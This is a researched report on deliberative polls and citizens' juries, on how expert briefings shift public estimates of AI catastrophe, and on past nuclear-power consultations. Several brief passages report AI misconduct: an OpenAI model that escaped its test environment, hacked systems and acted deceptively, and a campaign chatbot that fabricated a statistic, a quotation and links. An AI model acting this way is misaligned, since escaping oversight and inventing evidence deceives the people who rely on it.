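| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
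|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Continue DACA | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Give aid to Central America | 7.45, 7.19 | 3.77, 4.73 | 3.68, 2.46 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9, 3.21 | 7.0, 6.47 | 3.07, 3.26 |

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, reports that the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 most divisive proposals. On refugees and DACA, Democrats became less moderate, moving further towards the end of the scale they already favoured, but the gap shrank because Republicans moved even more in the same direction.

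Goyal and colleagues also looked at whether people changed order relative to one another. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of people. When there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. Four people form six pairs, so if one pair reverses, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If everyone moves up by two points, τ is 1 because every pair keeps its order.

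In two online polls that Stanford ran with Meta, discussion reordered opinions more than simply answering the questions twice did. τ, which measures how far opinions kept their order, was lower among participants than among controls on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. The controls drew closer together the second time without being briefed. Without a control group, the organisers might have credited discussion with that agreement.

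Goyal and colleagues take the reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their views. It suggests more than drift towards the average, but it can't show that they reconsidered well, because people who followed the most fluent speaker in their group would change places too.

Participants in earlier deliberative polls also learned facts about the issues. This shows that they took in the material, so the value of what they learned depends on how accurate the material was.

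Researchers disagree about whether reading or discussion changes opinions more. Fishkin and colleagues report that in deliberative polls where some people received only the information, those people's opinions changed little or not at all. But Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that attitudes in citizens' juries shifted more while jurors gathered information and reflected than during formal discussion, according to *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Both findings could be right, because people may read more carefully when they know they will soon have to explain themselves to strangers.

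### How long the changes last

Ten months after the Dallas weekend, participants' views on the most divisive proposals had moved much of the way back to where they started. When researchers compared these views with the control group's over the same period, the lasting effect seemed to disappear. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation needs to capture what people think while the arguments are fresh, so later forgetting doesn't invalidate it. That is reasonable if a government wants advice, but less reassuring if a company claims years later that the public accepted a risk.

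A year after the weekend event in Dallas, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. But the participants had agreed to spend a weekend in Dallas, while the controls had only agreed to fill in questionnaires, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their voting intentions during the campaign. A 24-point difference is large for one weekend, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

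### Sunstein's case that discussion breeds extremes

Sunstein (2000) argues in *Deliberative Trouble?* that discussion usually pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarisation, even though the members end up closer together. For example, if a group's median view of nuclear power is +2 on a scale from −5 to +5, its members would probably settle on about +3 after talking.

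Sunstein gives two main explanations. A group that leans one way will produce more arguments for that side, so its members hear a lopsided case. People also want others to think well of them, and may adjust their position once they learn where everyone else stands. In one experiment, people who learned one another's positions without discussion shifted about half as far as people who talked.

The first experiments were about risk. In 1961 James Stoner asked management students for the lowest odds of success they would accept in a gamble, such as the odds that a company would prove financially sound. After discussion, 12 of 13 groups accepted worse odds than their members had before, and the students' private opinions shifted too. Later researchers found questions that made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane despite severe stomach pain. The direction of the shift depended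 more on which way members leaned at the start than on any general taste for danger.

In the largest study, *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), about 3,000 people judged cases alone and then in six-person juries that had to agree. On a punishment scale from 0 to 8, juries whose median member started at 4 or more became harsher, and juries that started lower became more lenient. When the juries set fines in dollars, the amounts rose almost regardless of where they began. In a case about a defective yacht, the median individual chose $450,000 and the median jury $1 million. In 27% of cases, the jury's figure equalled or exceeded the highest that any member had proposed beforehand.

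Sunstein's *The outrage heuristic* (2024) explains why dollar awards also varied so much from jury to jury. Jurors broadly agreed about how badly a company had behaved, but the dollar scale had no upper limit and no reference points, so each juror had to invent a way of turning outrage into money. Asking people to state a tail risk as "1 in X" poses a similar problem, because X has no upper limit either.

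Political discussion can make like-minded groups more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative.

### The reply, and how strong it is

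Fishkin, his long-time collaborator Robert Luskin and their colleagues answer that a deliberative poll removes the conditions that produced these results. The briefing supplies arguments the group might not have thought of. Moderators bring up neglected points, random assignment mixes people with different views, and the confidential questionnaire weakens the pressure to conform.

The record of the 21 deliberative polls supports them. It covers 372 small groups that each discussed several issues, giving 2,601 pairs of group and issue. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of these pairs. The typical shift was towards the middle, by about 2% of the scale. Members' views moved closer together in about 60% of pairs, but usually by very little.

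Sunstein largely accepts that deliberative polls are different. He notes that in one, support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36% to 57%, the opposite of what group polarisation predicts. So there is strong evidence that a well-run deliberative poll doesn't routinely push groups to extremes. The evidence on why is weaker, because the polls adopt all the safeguards at once. Fishkin's team also supplied the data, and the 21-poll analysis compares each group with its own earlier answers, not with a control group.

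Private voting alone is probably not enough to keep deliberation from making views more extreme. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even people's anonymous opinions shifted this way when they talked with like-minded people.

Mixing people with different views seems to matter more. Sunstein describes an experiment in which discussion moved opinions towards the middle in groups of six, each with three people from one extreme and three from the other. Another study of opposed subgroups found that this happened most with obscure questions of fact and least with familiar public controversies such as capital punishment. Structure can also help. *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites recent work in which even like-minded groups became less extreme when organisers guided the discussion suitably.

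None of this fully protects a citizens' assembly, which has a briefing and a mix of people like a deliberative poll's but must reach agreement as a jury does. The wider evidence is also divided. Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on deliberation and polarisation, and Goyal and colleagues report that roughly half found that polarisation increased and half that it decreased.

### Who comes, who talks and who steers

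Sortition gives everyone a chance of being invited, but people decide whether to accept. Those who know or care little about a topic are especially likely to decline, as are young people and those with less education. Organisers can adjust the draw to correct for age and education, but they can correct for attitudes only if they ask about them.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 10% of the public is very worried about AI and organisers invite 10,000 people. If 6% of the worried accept and 2% of everyone else does, the volunteers will include 60 worried people and 180 others. The worried would make up a quarter of the volunteers, and they can still be overrepresented in the final group even if it matches the census perfectly. A control group doesn't solve this, since it measures only how much the event changed the kind of people who take part. Organisers would have to ask invitees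 about AI before the draw and balance the group on their answers.

Some participants talk more than others in discussion, and Sunstein cites evidence that groups give less weight to women, cultural minorities and other lower-status members. Deliberative polls seem to limit these inequalities. Across the 21 polls, groups moved towards the initial views of men, the better educated or the better off slightly less than half the time.

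Talkative members still influence quiet ones. Goyal and colleagues studied 116 student discussion groups on political, climate and economic reforms, using an AI model to rate 6,232 statements. When speakers expressed more support for a proposal, the group tended to move towards it, including members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views with examples or anecdotes, but not when they offered new information. The study had no control group, so the speakers may partly have voiced changes that were already happening.

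Moderators could steer a group without anyone noticing. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is evidence against obvious interference, but not against subtler kinds, such as following up on some comments more warmly than others.

Participants may also move towards whatever they think the organisers want. They have had a free trip, payment and a booklet that treats certain proposals as serious options. The controls had none of these, so comparing the two groups can't show whether participants were persuaded or were trying to please the organisers. In Dallas, at least, participants moved to the right on economic issues and to the left on the other four, which makes it less likely that they were simply trying to please liberal academics. A better test would give two groups the same weekend and arguments,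 but tell one that the sponsor supported the proposals and the other that the sponsor opposed them.

Assemblies face more direct pressure, because an authority may have to respond to their recommendations. For *Holding this space*, Parry (2024) interviewed 25 people who run mini-publics. One spent six days with a citizens' jury while the commissioning authority, afraid of a "no", pressed her to deliver a "maybe". She refused. Another described an authority that threatened to withhold payment until the contractors changed the citizens' final report. The interviewees often resisted such demands, but people who gave in may have been less willing to talk about it.

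Decisions made before an assembly meets can steer its conclusions. Curato, in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, warns that authorities can set the question too narrowly. For example, an assembly that may discuss only how to label AI products can't object to the products themselves. Curato also warns that outsiders often can't see who chose the experts or drafted the report.

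### What should carry over to tail risks

The procedures should work as well for AI catastrophe as for immigration. Organisers can recruit, brief and survey people in the same way, and a control group is even more useful when alarming news might break during the event. Opinions will probably move at least as far, because few people have thought at length about extinction from AI. Lindell cites studies in which people who knew less about a subject changed their minds more, and Sunstein thinks views people have thought about at length are the hardest to shift.

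A large change in opinion about catastrophic AI risk would be weaker evidence of good judgement than a similar change about health care. People discussing health care can compare the briefing booklet with their own hospital bills, and a neighbour can contradict it from experience. Nobody can do that with a catastrophe that has never happened. Almost every argument in the room will have come from the briefing, the experts or the news, so participants will be less likely to challenge any slant in those sources. If examples and anecdotes persuade people, as they seemed to among the students, a vivid story about a rogue AI might take the place that personal experience has in other debates.

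According to Sunstein, groups also tend to move towards the right answer when a member knows it, but no member knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Discussion might still correct factual mistakes about how models work or what a forecast assumed, but there is no reason to expect a group's final percentage to be more accurate than its first. The jury study gives a reason to avoid having a group agree on a number, at least on a scale without a fixed end. Collecting members' private estimates and reasons would be safer.

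The results on policy preferences should carry over better. People can judge whether a company should have to pay for outside testing, or who should be able to halt a training run, using what they already know about firms, governments and accidents. Stoner's experiments suggest that discussion could shift how much risk people accept, in a direction that depends on where the group started. In September 2026 most Americans already wanted AI development to slow down. An unmoderated group of people who held that view would probably become more cautious, even if it heard nothing new about the danger.

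## How far does an expert briefing move people's views of AI catastrophe?

An expert briefing on AI catastrophe might persuade people to believe something new, or mobilise them to sign a petition or call a politician. It might also improve their understanding, so that they can explain what the experts disagree about and why. People may understand both sides and keep the same estimate of the risk, or change it a great deal after hearing a gifted speaker without being able to justify the change. Informed public judgement depends on understanding, but most available studies measure persuasion or mobilisation.

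### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues and from AI safety researchers. One was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

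*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analysed the answers of the 89 attendees who completed an optional, anonymous survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Attendees also became more confident in their estimates.

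The 20-point jump in the median overstates the change. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Answers were grouped into seven bins, so the median jumps by a whole bin when a few people near the middle cross a boundary.

People who knew little about the subject moved most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change |
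|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. The four groups began with similar estimates, so newcomers ended the evening more alarmed than the self-described experts. That fits the idea that people who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. But only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to show that experts became calmer. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone surprised by the talk might well decide they had known little beforehand.

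### What the 70% means

The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", on the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". An answer of 70% is therefore not a forecast that AI will probably destroy humanity. Suppose an attendee puts the risk at 70% if nobody intervenes, sees an even chance that governments will intervene, and thinks that intervention would cut the risk to 10%. Their overall estimate is:

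0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

Someone could even have moved up after the talk because it convinced them that intervention was necessary and would work.

The bins are a bigger problem for measuring tail risk. The lowest was "under 5%", which would have included the median estimates of both the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament. The survey therefore couldn't capture most of the disagreement among specialists, and an attendee who went from 0.01% to 4% would have counted as unmoved. The choice of bins may also have raised the answers, since three of the seven were above 60%. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans by the research project AI Impacts. People gave much lower estimates when they chose from a set of buttons, two of which covered risks below 5%.

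Self-selection probably explains much of the high starting point, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question, though that question didn't include the assumption about companies or use bins. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 93% of the audience before Soares spoke. Self-selection can't by itself explain why answers rose during the evening, but people who had never heard of the book might have reacted quite differently, as might the 40 people who answered only the first survey.

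A control group would have helped to explain the rise. News could hardly have changed anyone's view within an hour, but some people change their answer whenever a survey repeats a question. When AI Impacts gave people a short argument and asked again, 20% moved up and 15% moved down. A control text about how AI might contribute to music production produced similar results. At Harvard, 33% moved up and 7% moved down, a large enough imbalance to suggest a real effect. Part of that effect could still be politeness, because people who have just heard a speaker warn of a danger may feel they ought to give it a higher rating. The obvious comparison would be a second audience that heard a sceptic for the same length of time.

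Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as a sign that people had revised their beliefs and not merely become unsure. But a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the argument is sound, and the survey didn't test whether anyone had understood the argument.

Other studies also lack a comparison group. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes research in the United States and the Netherlands in which every participant received an article or video about extinction. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence.

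Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned Americans to read one of five packets of articles. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained only warnings about catastrophe and other large harms. Afterwards, its 97 readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and expressed less confidence in safety testing. The evidence that their general view changed is very strong, since the data were about 147,000 times as likely if it had changed as if it had not. The evidence on safety testing is less reliable than it appears, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, always in the same order, and the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers.

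The readers clearly felt worse about AI, but we can't tell whether they had changed their minds about the risk of humans losing control of it, which was the subject of most of the warnings. We would expect something like this from Slovic's work on general good and bad feelings.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments in the first half of 2024. Participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about either extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

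Reading extinction headlines for a minute or two made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale. Average opinion in 21 deliberative polls moved by about 9%. The polls covered different subjects and asked different questions, but the comparison shows why the size of a change is a poor measure of how carefully people thought.

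Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction gave present harms a rating 0.42 points lower, out of ten, for how much they would matter if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the drop in the second experiment narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not show one. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

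There is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make individuals stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But people rated each danger separately, so they could give both a high score without having to choose. Legislators and funders have limited time and money, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings change what institutions pay attention to. An assembly has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a morning spent on extinction leaves less time for other topics.

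### Which messages make people act?

The Seismic Foundation wants the public to press governments for AI regulation. In October 2025 it tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

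Trippenbach and colleagues say they are campaigners looking for messages that work. They conclude that extinction is the wrong theme for building a movement, which is a reasonable reading of their data, but the test is weaker evidence of what people believe. A forced choice only ranks the themes, so the lowest-ranked theme could still be quite compelling. The researchers also didn't observe whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average substantially, as a message about an AI therapist did for the mental-health theme.

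They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect with dangers outside their experience. The test doesn't show which of these matters. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. This is weak evidence against the explanation about avoiding thoughts of death and for the one about unfamiliar dangers, though worries about war at the time may also have helped the weapons messages.

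The findings fit The Argument's poll, in which hardly any of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue. Campaigners therefore have good reason to talk about jobs instead of extinction. The members of a citizens' assembly have already agreed to spend a weekend on the subject, so the organiser doesn't need a message that gets their attention. Using the campaigners' most effective lines would probably make the briefing worse.

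In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested scripts on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to the liberals but not to the conservatives. In the second round the script instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to people who had earlier dismissed it. The consultants also changed other parts of the script and didn't assign people to the two versions at random, so this only suggests that describing the incident made the difference.

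In the first round, people supported all six safety measures that Engagious described, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Changing people's estimates of the danger might therefore have little effect on which rules they want. However, the groups were small and heard a script in favour of the measures.

### When people hear both sides

The Harvard event included counterarguments, but their effect is unknown because nobody surveyed the audience between the talk and the conversation. AI Impacts' first poll, of about 40 people, provided some evidence by accident because it listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 80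 polls. In later polls without the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average, by 1.3 points in the main poll of 500 people.

The project describes the polls as casual, and it didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not. The result still suggests that a few lines of rebuttal can reverse the effect of a briefing. The rebuttals may have worked because they came last, not because they were better. A commenter on the project's page proposed adding a reply to each one, which might reverse the direction again. When one side always speaks last in a briefing, the change in people's views may reflect the order of speakers.

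The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own estimates had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%. The same commenter suspected that the 5% figure led some of them to lower their estimates towards it. Someone who lowers a casual guess after learning what specialists think has arguably become better informed, even if campaigners would call that a failure. Such a change could also be anchoring, and it is hard to tell which unless people explain their answers.

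### Briefings from AI systems

An AI system could answer each participant's own questions for as long as they liked, which no human witness has time to do. Experiments show that such conversations can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied how the AI argued with them. It was much less effective when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Neither halving the length of its replies nor warning people that it would try to persuade them made a clear difference. The facts seem to account for most of the effect, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a briefing to inform people.

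But evidence can't yet settle the probability of an AI catastrophe the way it can settle whether many conspiracy theories are true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so the fact that an AI changed people's minds is not evidence that it told them the truth.

Campaigners have built a chatbot to argue that AI could kill everyone. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* reports that some users gave it top marks for changing their minds, but only people who chose to rate it are counted. When a critic asked it about expert surveys, it made up a figure of 69% and a quotation, and gave links that led nowhere. Its maker replied that the bot does make up links, but that such questions are rare and most conversations are about the arguments themselves. That defence would not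 satisfy a citizens' assembly, whose members have no other source to check against. Organisers could check every claim afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used language models and professional fact-checkers to check 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations, so checking the claims from a weekend for 200 people should be manageable.

People's feelings about AI also affect how they judge a briefing from an AI. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), Germans read an article stressing either AI's progress or its risks, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The progress article left people less afraid, and less fearful people rated the chatbot somewhat better. An AI that briefs people about the dangers of AI might therefore lose some of their trust. Balance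 may help. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots offering several viewpoints won trust across the political spectrum, even from people with strong conspiracy beliefs. The missing experiment would randomly assign people to an AI arguing for a high risk, an AI arguing for a low one, or both in turn, and then test what they have understood.

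### Reading, listening and talking

Comparing people who get only a booklet with people who attend a weekend event can't show whether reading or discussion changes more minds, because those who attend may read more closely.

Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and their colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of preparation in a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Every participant prepared for two issues, the expansion of an airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. The researchers surveyed them between the two discussions, when everyone had prepared for both issues but discussed only one. Discussion hardly changed views on the airport, a familiar local controversy, but changed views on revenue sharing much more. AI catastrophe is also less familiar than the airport was, so discussion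 might change views on it too. However, the sessions included answers from experts, so the design doesn't separate the effect of listening to them from that of talking with other participants.

Organisers could separate the effect of the experts from that of the small-group discussions by surveying people after the booklet, after the experts spoke, and after the discussions. Half the groups would meet before hearing the experts, so that the order didn't decide the result. If most of the change in views came straight after the experts spoke, the choice of experts would deserve far more scrutiny than the skill of the moderators.

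### How to brief people when experts disagree

Organisers of a deliberation on AI catastrophe must decide what a balanced briefing would be. Even an honest way of choosing witnesses can produce an unbalanced one. If an organiser drew four witnesses at random from a list of experts, all four would fall on the same side of the median estimate about one time in eight (2 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>), and the members would not know. Organisers can prevent this by asking experts for their estimates first and then choosing witnesses from each part of the range.

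A single consensus document gives everyone the same claims, and critics from every side can check it before the event. Official-sounding agreement can also persuade people. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI. This persuasive effect makes a consensus document dangerous where experts disagree. Its writers would have to choose a number that few of them believe or a vague phrase like "a serious possibility". The format works best for facts that experts on both sides accept, such as how developers test models and what past incidents involved.

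Paired advocates let people hear each case from someone who believes it, and each advocate can expose the weak points in the other's case. The usual worry is false balance, because pairing two speakers suggests that experts are evenly divided even when nearly all of them agree with one speaker. Experts are divided on AI catastrophe, so pairing misleads less than it would on whether the climate is warming. But it can still leave out the middle of the range. If one advocate puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% and the other at 0.01%, nobody speaks for the many experts who say 2% or 3%. People can also be swayed by which advocate is more fluent and which speaks last, so the advocates should take turns closing.

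Giving members a range of estimates avoids the theatre. Organisers could tell them that in the 2022 tournament a quarter of experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or lower and another quarter put it at 12% or higher. But members may then settle on the middle of the range, which could be the arithmetic mean of the two figures (about 6%) or the geometric mean (about 1.7%). The median estimate was 3%. Organisers should present the median and the whole spread, and explain the reasons behind the estimates, because without those reasons members can discuss only whom to trust.

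Members could also choose the witnesses themselves, which is the best protection against an organiser who wants a particular answer. Most members won't know whom to ask for, though, and may pick the most famous names or people who share their fears. A shortlist could help, but it would give the organisers back much of their control over the choice. It seems more useful to let members request extra witnesses after the first day, once they know what they still don't understand.

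An assembly on AI could reasonably combine these methods by starting with a document of agreed facts and the full spread of estimates, then hearing advocates and a witness from the middle of the range, and then calling other witnesses. Nobody can say yet how much the choice of briefing would matter, but a large deliberative poll could find out by randomly assigning different briefings to its small groups. If the groups still reached similar views on a policy such as compulsory outside testing, a government would have some reason to think that those views didn't depend on who wrote the briefing.

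## What did citizens conclude about other rare disasters?

Between 2012 and 2017, public authorities in Japan, the United States, South Australia and South Korea each asked a group of ordinary citizens to study a danger that was unlikely but could be very large. Three groups studied nuclear power or nuclear waste, and the fourth studied asteroids. The citizens were advising on upcoming decisions, unlike participants in a survey experiment.

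The citizens' attitudes to rare disasters differed. The South Koreans voted to finish two nuclear reactors, the Japanese moved towards closing all of theirs, the South Australians refused to store other countries' nuclear waste, and the Americans wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars looking for asteroids.

### South Korea: finish these two, then build fewer

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in 2017 after promising to cancel Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction. Builders had completed almost 30% of the work and spent about $1.4 billion, according to the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International. Moon suspended construction and had an independent committee ask the public whether to cancel the reactors.

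The committee interviewed 20,006 people by telephone and invited 500 citizens to deliberate. Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, records that 478 of them came to an orientation day in September and 471 stayed until the final vote. The citizens received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the chapters on procedure and on the science and history of nuclear power, and each side wrote its own case. After a month of reading and presentations, the citizens met from 13 to 15 October.

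In the last of four surveys, 59.5% voted to resume construction of two nuclear reactors in South Korea and 40.5% to abandon it. The committee's chairman said support for resuming had grown during the process and that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung, 2017, The Korea Times). People gave a stable electricity supply as one of their main reasons, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

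Power Magazine reports that 53.2% of the same 471 people wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power overall, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted it to rely more. Since 59.5% wanted to finish these reactors, at least 12.7% (59.5 + 53.2 − 100) must have wanted both to finish them and to cut back overall. If that 12.7% had voted against finishing the reactors, resuming construction would have lost by 46.8% to 53.2%.

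Moon accepted the result. He promised to resume construction quickly and asked the voters who had supported his pledge to accept the result too, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

### Japan: towards zero, for a few months

Japan's deliberative poll took place on 4 and 5 August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The government asked what share of the country's electricity should come from nuclear power in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20% to 25%. All three options were below the 2010 share, which was 26% according to The Japan Times (2012).

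Organisers telephoned 6,849 voters. Of these, 285 came to Tokyo, where they spent about six hours talking in groups of about 15 and questioning experts. They answered the same questions by telephone, on arrival and after the discussions. Eco-Business' *Deliberative opinion poll conducted on future energy choices* describes the format, and the Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions* gives the results.

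| Measure | By telephone | On arrival | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported zero nuclear power | 32.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Average score for zero, out of 10 | 6.92 | 6.90 | 7.31 |

Support for the 15% option fell from 16.8% to 15.4%, and support for 20% to 25% stayed at 13%. People counted as supporters of an option if they scored it at least 6 out of 10 and higher than every other option. By that rule, about a quarter of participants still had no clear favourite at the end.

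About 60% of the rise in support for zero came before anyone had joined a discussion. The average score for zero did not change during that early rise, so people may have scored the other options lower rather than come to like zero more, or they may have answered differently on paper than on the telephone. After the discussions the average score rose too, which is better evidence that the weekend made zero more attractive.

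The organisers also asked what mattered most in choosing energy sources. The importance of safety rose from 8.88 to 9.27 out of 10, and that of a stable supply rose from 7.66 to 8.05. The importance of preventing global warming fell from 7.10 to 6.80, and that of cost barely changed. The safety scores measure how much people cared about safety, not how likely they thought another accident was.

*Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) reports that participants could find no authority, even among nuclear specialists, that they trusted to judge the key questions. They therefore had a reason to set the experts' probabilities aside. Presenting the accident risk more clearly would not have helped much if people doubted whoever supplied the numbers.

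The poll was one part of a national debate that also included public hearings and written comments. White (2015), in *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, reports that nearly 90% of the 89,124 written comments favoured ending nuclear power, and that weekly protests outside the prime minister's office drew crowds that organisers put at 100,000 or more. A review panel concluded that at least half of citizens wanted a society that did not depend on nuclear energy. In September, ministers set a goal of making zero nuclear power possible in the 2030s, which most people took to mean by the end of 2039.

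The cabinet then agreed only to take the strategy "into account". The governing party lost an election in December, and the new government started its review from the energy plan that predated Fukushima. Its own plan, approved in 2014, again called nuclear power an important source of electricity. A former official involved in the debate told White that the government would have chosen 15% without the debate and the protests. That is probably right, but nobody can say how much of the change was due to the 285 participants rather than the protesters.

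### South Australia: no, under any circumstances

In May 2016 a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) recommended that South Australia import nuclear waste and store it for profit. The plan covered 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, according to Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*.

World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* describes how the state government consulted the public in three stages. First, a citizens' jury of 50 people chose the parts of the commission's report that everyone needed to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 information sessions around the state. Finally, a second jury of about 350 people considered "under what circumstances, if any" the state could "pursue the opportunity" to take other countries' waste.

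The second jury met over three weekends in October and November. Two thirds of its members rejected the plan "under any circumstances". Their 50-page report raised concerns about economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). We can't tell from a vote at the end how many members had changed their minds.

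Both sides criticised the process. World Nuclear News, which covers the industry, complained that the selection favoured people who had opted in, who may well have held stronger views than most South Australians. Green, who edits a newsletter critical of nuclear power, thought the government had set up the jury to manufacture support for the plan, though the jury did not back it.

The premier, Jay Weatherill, at first said the debate was not over. The opposition leader declared the plan dead the following week, and Weatherill also called it dead in 2017, according to a post on the activist website Linksunten. The head of a business lobby attributed the plan's failure to both the opposition party and the jury.

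### Why did one public build and two refuse?

| | South Korea, 2017 | Japan, 2012 | South Australia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to finish two reactors | Nuclear share of electricity in 2030 | Whether to import waste |
| Already built | Almost 30% of the project | 50 reactors, two of them running | Nothing |
| Result | 59.5% for finishing | 46.7% for zero | Two thirds against |
| Prominent reasons | Stable supply | Safety | Economics, trust, safety, consent |
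| What the authorities did | Resumed building | Set a goal of zero, dropped after an election | Abandoned the plan |

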